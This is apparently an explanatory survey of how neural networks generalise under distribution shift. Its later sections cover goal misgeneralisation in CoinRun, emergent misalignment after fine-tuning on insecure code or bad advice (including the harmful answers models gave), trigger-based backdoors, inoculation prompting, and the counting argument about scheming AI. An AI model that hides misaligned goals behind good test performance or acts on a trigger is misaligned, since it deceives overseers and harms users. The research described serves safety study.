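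In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten trained networks on Camelyon17, using different seeds and one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on hospitals seen in training did worse on the new one, though their accuracy on the familiar ones differed only slightly. The pattern became much clearer when they also trained sets of last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

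They also showed how earlier studies could have missed the inverse relation. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the plot became a vertical band, because accuracy on familiar data was similar across the models while accuracy on shifted data varied widely. Keeping only the models with the best accuracy on familiar data will hide the relation for the same reason.

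Memorised noise can also cause a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can be enough. The earlier example of a harmless perfect fit suggests why. The model in that example stored its 100 residuals in the weights of 10,000 irrelevant features, which added only 2% of the noise variance to the error. But these weights form a vector of length about $10\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the label noise. If the irrelevant features shift by a total distance of 0.1 in the direction of that vector, every output moves by $\sigma$ and the error grows by the full noise variance. A shift in a random direction would do far less harm.

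Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some inputs falls. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on four-fifths of the shifted images and lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 80%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. For chest X-rays, MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. A search through many subsets will find some reversals by chance, but the images in these subsets also share recognisable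 features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best methods designed for shifted data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) attributes such results to the test sets, which mostly leave out shifts that make a shortcut harmful. If so, the straight lines are good evidence about shifts like those in the test sets but weak evidence about a shift that reverses a shortcut.

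### Predicting the new accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy on new data from unlabelled inputs. One measures how often pairs of networks make the same prediction. When the networks' accuracies on the new data, plotted against their accuracies on the original data, lie on a line, their agreement rates plotted the same way lie on nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore use the agreement rates to estimate accuracy on the new data.

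Estimating accuracy from the agreement between two networks fails when both use the same shortcut, because they then give the same wrong answers. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement matches accuracy almost perfectly when there is no misleading correlation, but overestimates it when there is one. Many other methods have the same weakness. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), current methods failed on datasets whose groups had strong misleading correlations. They worked much better on groups without them, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between predicted and actual accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues' result gives reason to expect such failures, since every label-free method must assume something about the new labels.

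### What broad pre-training changes

Training on very broad data is another way to prepare for a shift. In the example with kinds A and B, the possible error on an even mix ranged from 0.5% to 50.5% because the data contained no B. If a broader training set includes B, the network no longer has to extrapolate to it, and we can measure its error on B directly. An improvement on shifted data may therefore mean only that the training set now includes similar data.

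Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images did better on both familiar and shifted data, but their scores fell on the same line as those of networks trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pre-trained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pre-training helps with cameras in new places because ImageNet shows animals and objects from more angles than the wildlife cameras do. Those extra angles would not help with satellite images, which all look straight down.

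CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images and can classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Alec Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both were 76.2% accurate on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same classes CLIP was 60.2% accurate and the ResNet 25.2%.

The internet contains many sketches, so CLIP may have seen more of them. Radford and colleagues looked for test images that had near-duplicates in the training data and found that removing those images from the tests hardly changed the scores. This doesn't rule out an effect from training images that are similar but not duplicates. In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images that most closely resembled the shifted test images, so that the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. CLIP retrained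 on the rest lost accuracy on some tests but still did well overall. In 2024 they trained CLIP only on natural photographs. Its accuracy on drawings, paintings and other artistic renderings was then much lower, and they concluded that much of CLIP's apparent robustness comes from having seen the same styles in training.

The two experiments are compatible, because CLIP seems able to generalise from some sketches to rather different ones, but much less well from photographs to sketches. Broad training data therefore help most with shifts they already contain in some form. For many commercial models, outsiders can't check whether the training data contain a particular shift, because the developers don't publish the data.

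Models trained on broad data also rely on some shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about images, using pictures where a misleading correlation suggests the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on more kinds of misleading correlation improved accuracy on kinds the models hadn't seen in fine-tuning. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, which suggests that the models had used those correlations to answer ordinary questions.

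### Longer problems and new combinations

A problem can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way or is longer than the training examples. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the training set contained "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of other verbs, the best network correctly carried out about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice". In another experiment, they trained networks on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, and the best network got 21% right.

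Such failures depend strongly on how the architecture divides up the problem. To find the shortest path to every point of a road map, for example, we can repeatedly apply

$$d_{\text{new}}(u)=\min_v\big[d(v)+\text{length}(v,u)\big],$$

where $v$ runs over the neighbours of $u$. Xu and colleagues studied graph networks, which apply one small network to every connection and combine the results at each point. If the graph network adds up the results, the small networks have to imitate a minimum, and a ReLU network won't do that correctly outside its training range. If it takes the minimum instead, they only have to learn $d+\text{length}$, which is linear. In their experiments on shortest paths and two other problems, graph networks with suitable built-in operations and training data predicted well on larger graphs and unseen connection lengths.

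The same idea helps with arithmetic. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 20 digits. They marked each digit with its position in the number, and the best networks were up to 99% accurate on 100-digit numbers. The same year, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues used different markers to train networks that could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but the result depended heavily on the random seed and the order of the training data.

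Writing out intermediate steps can also turn a long problem into many familiar short ones. In 2022 Cem Anil and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on short problems generalized poorly to longer ones, even when the models were larger. The models did far better when their prompts contained worked examples with every step written out.

Errors accumulate over a long problem even when every step is familiar. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 10-step solution is right 90% of the time and a 100-step solution 37% of the time. Low accuracy on long problems is therefore weak evidence of a failure to generalise. This was part of a dispute in 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that the accuracy of language models trained to reason at length collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. With ten discs, the Tower of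 Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish only about 36% of the time. Critics also pointed out that some answers exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the other puzzles had no solution.

Changing the order of the input can matter as much as changing its length. A language model that has learned a fact in the form "A is the parent of B" often can't answer when the question starts from B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether such models lack the concept of an inverse relation. The models failed equally often on symmetric relations, such as marriage, where no inverse is needed. A diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write from left to right, answered both forms about equally well. The failure therefore seems to come mainly from the order in which the model produces words, and training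 on more facts written in the same order might not fix it.

The table lists what we can expect under a shift, and on what conditions.

| Expectation | Assumption it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting gives the error on a new mix of inputs | Labels depend on inputs as before, and every new kind of input occurred in training | Proof |
| The new error is at most the old error plus half the distance between the distributions | Some function in the family does well on both ($\lambda$ is near zero) | Proof by Ben-David and colleagues; checking $\lambda$ requires new labels |
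| A ReLU network eventually continues in a straight line | None | Proof; Xu and colleagues found that it happens close to the data |
| A ReLU network extrapolates a linear target correctly | Training inputs cover every direction | Proof for idealised networks, and experiments |
| Outputs drift towards a cautious constant | The loss makes that constant cautious, and inputs are neither very large nor adversarial | Eight datasets tested by Kang and colleagues; no general proof |
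| The model with the best familiar accuracy is also best on shifted data | The shift doesn't make a useful feature misleading | Straight lines in many tests by Miller and colleagues; reversals found by Salaudeen and colleagues and others |
| Broad pre-training helps under a shift | The pre-training data contain similar inputs | Experiments that removed images from CLIP's training data |
| A network solves longer problems than it trained on | Architecture or written steps reduce them to familiar parts, and each step is very reliable | Success on graphs and addition in some designs; failures in others |

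## Which rule do agents and language models learn when the training data allow several?

A classifier that fails under a distribution shift gives a wrong label, but a network that acts over many steps can also fail by competently pursuing something its designers didn't intend. This can happen when two rules score equally well in training but lead to different actions later.

### The coin at the end of the level

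Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The rules "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward on every training level.

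When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward. An agent that died or got stuck would show a failure of capability instead. The behaviour was consistent across seeds, so it came from the method's inductive bias rather than a few unlucky runs.

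The agent still picks up many coins because they lie in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go to the end" is itself ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, although the critic typically gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall". The coin made no clear difference to the critic's values.

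To distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, the researchers compared two explanations of the path $\tau$ that it takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The sum on the left runs over possible goals $R$, and the one on the right over fixed behaviours $d$ that pursue no goal. Each $\eta$ is a prior. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid, an agent that kept going to the goal's old position was goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and one that got stuck with probability 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also classifies only behaviour, so a positive result doesn't show that the network contains an explicit goal.

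### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent heading for the end happens to collect a randomly placed coin 56% of the time, its average reward is only $0.02\times0.44$, or about 0.9%, below that of an agent that always gets the coin. But this is the only difference in reward between the two rules, and 100,000 levels would include 2,000 with a moved coin.

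According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in it. These training levels excluded the rule "go to the end", but they still fit many others, including rules that treat each training level separately. The inductive bias therefore helped the agent learn a rule that also found coins outside that area.

Other games needed more variation or were ambiguous in other ways:

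| Training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | A choice between a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Open chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

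When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese in the first maze appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. For the line and the gem, the training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal, so the preference for colour came from the learning method. The agent needed keys to open chests during training, and the researchers suggest that collecting keys was also easier to learn because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

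### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A similar ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model on one kind of behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and called for the eradication of humans, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

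Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*. About 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions they selected, and about 6% were misaligned on a wider set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave practically no misaligned answers.

They also trained models on control datasets. One contained secure code, and another contained insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. Neither had a comparable effect, so the cause can't be fine-tuning on code in general, or insecure code regardless of context.

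At least two rules fit the insecure-code data. The narrow rule is to write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. The general rule is to behave harmfully everywhere. Both rules give the same output on every training example, so their fine-tuning loss is the same. Earlier training had taught the model to be helpful and harmless, but the fine-tuning data contained no examples of helpful, harmless behavior on other subjects.

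The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and nearly all were coherent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a matched control for the medical data, with 7,049 bad answers paired with good ones.

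Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets that cause the effect. Twelve of the datasets had control versions with the same prompts but harmless answers, and models trained on these controls showed almost no misalignment.

### Why training finds the general rule

Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated this preference in 2026. They found that a model can learn the narrow rule, giving bad advice about medicine and little else, if training also penalises it for changing its predictions on other subjects. But they concluded that the general rule is more efficient, because it reached a lower training loss with parameter changes of the same size, and more stable, because random disturbances to the parameters harmed it less.

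A linear model shows how efficiency can favour the general rule. Its output is the strength of harmful behaviour, and its inputs are two numbers that describe the prompt. The first is 1 for every prompt, and the second is 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Every training example is a medical question, $(1,\,0.5)$, with a desired output of 1.

| Solution | Weights | Length of weight vector | Output on medical questions | Output on other questions |
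|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow rule | $(0,\,2)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from zero | $(0.8,\,0.4)$ | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector that fits, as it did in the regression example. This solution is close to the general rule because most of a medical question's description applies to every prompt. If the second number were 3 instead of 0.5, medical questions would stand out more, and the output on other questions would be only 0.1. Adding one example on another subject, with a desired output of 0, makes the narrow rule the only perfect fit.

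Experiments with triggers show that contrasting examples also narrow the rule a language model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on 6,000 insecure code answers to prompts that contained a special sequence of characters, the trigger, and 6,000 secure answers to prompts that didn't. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present and aligned answers when it wasn't. It had learned to restrict the harmful behaviour to prompts with the trigger, but not to questions about code, because no training example penalised misaligned answers to other questions with the trigger.

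Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a less misaligned solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice under several such schedules. Then they looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the other.

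With only 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 19 points. With 200 or more, it was between 1.5 and 4 points, so the larger differences were probably due to the small number of questions. Overall, runs with a lower training loss were more misaligned. The researchers can't tell whether all the schedules led to the same solution or to different misaligned solutions. They varied only the schedule, for one model and one dataset, so the result is compatible with the narrow solution that Soligo's team found by adding a penalty.

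Zhang and colleagues also found a pattern like the one in the linear model, where the effect on a new prompt depends on its overlap with the training prompts. They measured this overlap in the network's internal activations before fine-tuning. When a test prompt overlapped more with the training prompts, fine-tuning changed its activations in a direction more similar to theirs. In a middle layer, a curve fitted to the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with about 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%.

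### Harmless data and training prompts

Some datasets have surprising effects even though none of their answers are harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The rule "answer as someone in that period would" also fits the training data, and it is much more general than "use outdated names for birds".

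Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for recorder solos played out of tune. This also produced emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. A rule such as "continue the harmful behaviour" can't explain this result, because the data contain no harmful behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model nevertheless associates the answers with malice.

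Tan and colleagues found that a short instruction in the training data can change what a model learns. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits, which it also applied to other questions. When the training prompts began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals. Tan and colleagues call adding such an instruction *inoculation prompting*.

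They attribute this to the instruction making the answers less surprising. Suppose the model initially gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, and the instruction raises this to 0.9. The cross-entropy loss falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training has little left to correct. The model can follow a rule it has already learned, "speak Spanish when told to", without learning to speak Spanish everywhere.

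The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially reduced misaligned answers in models trained on insecure code, the unpopular tastes or answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws in the code did not prevent the misalignment. Tan and colleagues argue that the security class in Betley's control experiment works similarly, by giving the model an innocent explanation for the insecure code.

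But the harmful behaviour can remain available under other prompts. Some of the inoculated models still showed broad misalignment when prompted with "You write insecure code", an instruction never used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts which restore a suppressed behaviour tend to put the network in an internal state close to that of inoculated training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in models from one family. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. Earlier work found that prompts which do produce it tend to inoculate better.

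### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment many times, but its measured size depends on the method. Usually another language model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues cite work showing that the rate of misaligned answers changes with the judge, the thresholds and the answer format, and that this method doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

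Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of harmful behaviour had very different profiles across the eight kinds, so "behave harmfully everywhere" only roughly describes what these models learn. The researchers trained each model once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the profiles depend on the random seed.

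Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a model with 14 billion parameters but questioned whether it is as easy to reverse as it appears. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. 40 examples of good advice seemed to restore the model, which then resisted further bad advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden change of direction in the trained weights, but this change appeared only in the first phase of fine-tuning.

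Forgetting may explain part of the effect. Fine-tuning can weaken what a model learned in safety training, whatever rule the new data suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the best-rated and the worst-rated human answers to the same chemistry questions from an internet forum. Both sets produced broad misalignment, though the worst-rated answers produced more. If good answers have this effect too, some of the misalignment doesn't come from copying harmful behaviour. This result differs from those of the matched controls, and the report of it is brief, so it needs independent confirmation.

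### The counting argument about scheming

CoinRun and emergent misalignment show that training can produce an unintended rule when several rules fit the training data. Some people have argued that advanced AI systems will probably acquire unintended goals simply because there are so many such goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a version of this argument about *schemers*, AI systems that perform well in training to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems.

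The argument is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because many more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training. On this view, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as wanting what the training rewards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, provided that doing well in training helps it gain power to pursue that goal.

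Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual model, when training may favor one class of models over another. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he likes the food better. Even a huge count need not produce a high probability. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run has many more.

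He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to dismiss it. Partly for this reason, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is goal-directed, somewhat above human level, aware of its situation and trained by standard methods.

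Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit. One of their examples is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two numbers with up to four digits. As with the 7-bit functions, almost all the functions that fit the training problems fail on the rest, yet real networks learn to add, even though they can represent the bad functions too. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and the networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy with test accuracy no better than chance. Ordinary training on the same task reached a test accuracy of 98.5%.

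They object to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a paradox about drawing a random chord in a circle. We can ask how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle:

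| How we choose the chord | Probability that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Two random points on the circumference | 1/3 |
| A random point on a radius, with the chord at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| A random point in the disc as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

"Random" has no definite meaning here until we describe the process that produces the chord. For a neural network, that process is training.

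### Answers to the overfitting comparison

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several people, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, defended a corrected argument that counts parameter settings or programs instead of functions, which favours simple functions. If a program has 20,000 bits and a rule uses 1,000 of them, the other 19,000 can take any values, so $2^{19{,}000}$ programs follow the rule. A table of the 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves at most $2^{6{,}000}$ programs for it. By this count, a network should learn addition and not memorise the table, as long as addition takes far fewer bits. The failure of the argument that counts functions is therefore no objection to the one that counts programs.

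We can apply the corrected count to schemers. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a model's probability. Specifying the intended goal takes $K$ bits, the additional machinery for scheming takes $M$ bits, and a fraction $q$ of the total probability over goals belongs to goals that would lead to scheming. If both kinds of model do equally well in training and are otherwise alike, then

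$$\frac{\text{probability of a schemer}}{\text{probability of the intended model}}=\frac{q\,2^{-M}}{2^{-K}}=q\,2^{K-M}.$$

With $q=\tfrac12$, $K=50$ and $M=30$, a schemer is about 500,000 times as probable as the intended model. With $M=70$ instead, the intended model is about 2 million times as probable as a schemer. The number of possible goals affects the result only through $q$, which can't exceed 1, so the result depends mainly on the difference between $K$ and $M$.

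Carlsmith expects $K$ to be modest, because any capable system needs concepts such as honesty and human values, and specifying a goal may only require pointing to a concept the system already has. He also expects training to disfavor schemers because of the extra reasoning they have to do, and thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. A participant in the discussion replies that if we are asking about systems that can already plan and deceive, much of $M$ is already present and we shouldn't count it again.

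Another answer is that held-out examples can reveal overfitting but not scheming. A network that overfits does badly on them, so thousands of experiments have shown that ordinary training usually avoids overfitting. A schemer would do well on them, because good performance is part of its strategy. The success of deep learning therefore refutes uniform counting but isn't direct evidence against scheming.

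Belrose argues that the relevant prior for neural networks is the probability of each function under random initial parameters, not its description length. Mingard and colleagues measured that prior for very small networks and found that it did favour simple functions. Nobody has measured it for the goals of a large language model, and training could change the result, as it did in the guess-and-check experiments.

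Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. On their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and a goal is how people describe the resulting behaviour. The CoinRun agent partly supports this view, because its actor and critic did not share a goal. But people could still use a goal description to predict that the agent would run past the coin, so such a description can be useful even if no part of the network stores a goal.

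People who expect scheming because many goals allow it must assume that training gives those goals a large total weight, even after any penalty for the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which requires assuming a strong bias against schemers. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Tan and colleagues' model did learn to switch from aligned to misaligned answers when a short trigger appeared, but 12,000 training examples had taught it when to insert security flaws. A schemer would have to learn such a switch without examples of the harmful behaviour.

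## Can testing show which function a network has learned?

Tan and colleagues trained a model to insert security flaws after a trigger, and it would pass any test that leaves the trigger out. Engineers still rely mainly on tests to learn how a network behaves, and we can calculate how much passing a test establishes.

### What a test set proves

Suppose a network fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and we test it on $n$ independent inputs. The probability that it passes every test is

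$$(1-p)^n\le e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is $3/n$ or more, the network's chance of passing all $n$ tests is at most $e^{-3}$, or just under 5%. So if a network passes them all, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A network just under that limit would still fail about 300 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, we would need 3 million tests without a failure.

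Most networks fail some tests, and then we can use Hoeffding's inequality. Setting $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}=0.05$ gives

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},$$

which is 1.4 percentage points for $n=10{,}000$. So if a network gets 500 of 10,000 test examples wrong, its true error rate is between 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence.

Both results hold only if the test examples are fresh, independent draws, nobody has used them to choose the network, and the inputs the network receives in use come from the same distribution. Using the test examples to choose the network does limited harm if we know how many candidates there were. If an engineer tests 100 finished networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps one that made no mistakes, the limit on its error rate rises from 0.03% to $\ln(100/0.05)/10{,}000$, or about 0.08%. If the inputs in use come from another distribution, the test results may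 not limit the error rate.

Even when all three conditions hold, a test set can't distinguish between functions that differ only on inputs it is unlikely to contain. Suppose two functions agree except on one input in a million. A test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including any on which they differ. Otherwise, both functions get the same score. The difference hardly matters while such inputs stay rare, but a shift in the inputs can make them common. Test results are also a poor guide to how a network will behave in use if it responds to signs of being tested, because the test inputs then differ from the inputs in use in the feature that changes its behaviour.

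### Tests for particular differences

If we suspect that two candidate functions differ in some respect, we can choose test inputs that would reveal the difference. D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations *stress tests* and describe several ways to build them.

A subgroup test reports results separately for part of the test set, such as patients over 80. If these patients make up 1% of 10,000 test cases and the network gets all 100 right, its failure rate for them could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. A shifted test uses data from other conditions, such as photographs from a new camera. A matched test compares the network's outputs for inputs that differ in one respect, such as two job applications identical except for the applicant's name. If the name shouldn't matter, a change in the output reveals a fault, even when nobody knows what the right output is.

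D'Amour and colleagues used a shifted test on models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which ones matter, so researchers sort them into clusters and use one representative from each. The team built 1,000 linear models with different representatives, using data from mostly British participants. The models did about equally well on further British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135. Representatives chosen by a standard tool gave slightly better predictions than the others for the British participants, but no better predictions for the participants from other backgrounds.

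The second test revealed these differences because the researchers already suspected that ancestry would matter. Stress tests can't cover a difference nobody has thought of. A single failed pair of job applications proves that names affect the network's output, but passing any number of these pairs doesn't show how the network responds to other differences.

### Training networks to disagree

Designers can also use training to find inputs on which well-fitting functions differ. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis, which needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Training fits each head to the labelled data and penalises related predictions between heads on the unlabelled inputs.

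The penalty is the *mutual information* between the predictions $u$ and $v$ of two heads,

$$I=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\,\ln\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)},$$

which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. Suppose that the unlabelled pictures show waterbirds and landbirds equally often, each half the time on water and half the time on land, and that the first head classifies by the bird.

| Second head | Pictures on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
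|---|---|---|
| Classifies by the bird | 0% | 0.69 |
| Classifies by the bird, with the labels swapped | 100% | 0.69 |
| Classifies by the background | 50% | 0 |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour a head that uses the same feature as the first head but swaps the labels. The mutual information penalty favours the head that uses the background. An optional term keeps each head from giving nearly all the unlabelled inputs the same label.

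A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the designers keep the head that gets the most right. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right wherever they disagree. If the better head is right on 80% of such inputs, 16 labels are enough to identify it with about 99% probability. If the heads disagreed on only 1% of inputs, we would need to label about 1,600 randomly chosen inputs to get the same information.

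Lee and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds without the exceptions, so the background predicted every training label. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handled worst. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4%. Two ordinary networks combined reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%. Choosing is useful only if one of the candidates has learned the right feature.

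DivDis needs exceptions in its unlabelled data, though nobody has to label them. If the unlabelled pictures also showed every waterbird on water, nothing would cause two heads that both fitted the training labels to differ. The method also did less well on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55%. A rival method reached 81% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 41% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

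Two heads may also be too few. Teney and colleagues, who trained several networks to rely on different parts of a picture, object that two models can't cover a task with four predictive features, as in one of their datasets. Lee and colleagues' method allows more heads. In a toy problem with two inputs, they used 20, which together covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data. Researchers can't check coverage this way for photographs, because they don't know the full set of functions that fit well.

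### What a model assumes when it learns something new

When a network learns a new task from a few examples, its predictions for the remaining inputs reveal its inductive bias. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *inductive bias probe*, which uses these predictions to test whether a model that predicts sequences well has also learned the system that produces them.

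In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move, then gave random labels of 0 or 1 to boards and fine-tuned each model on 100 labelled sequences. A model that extrapolates from the board should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

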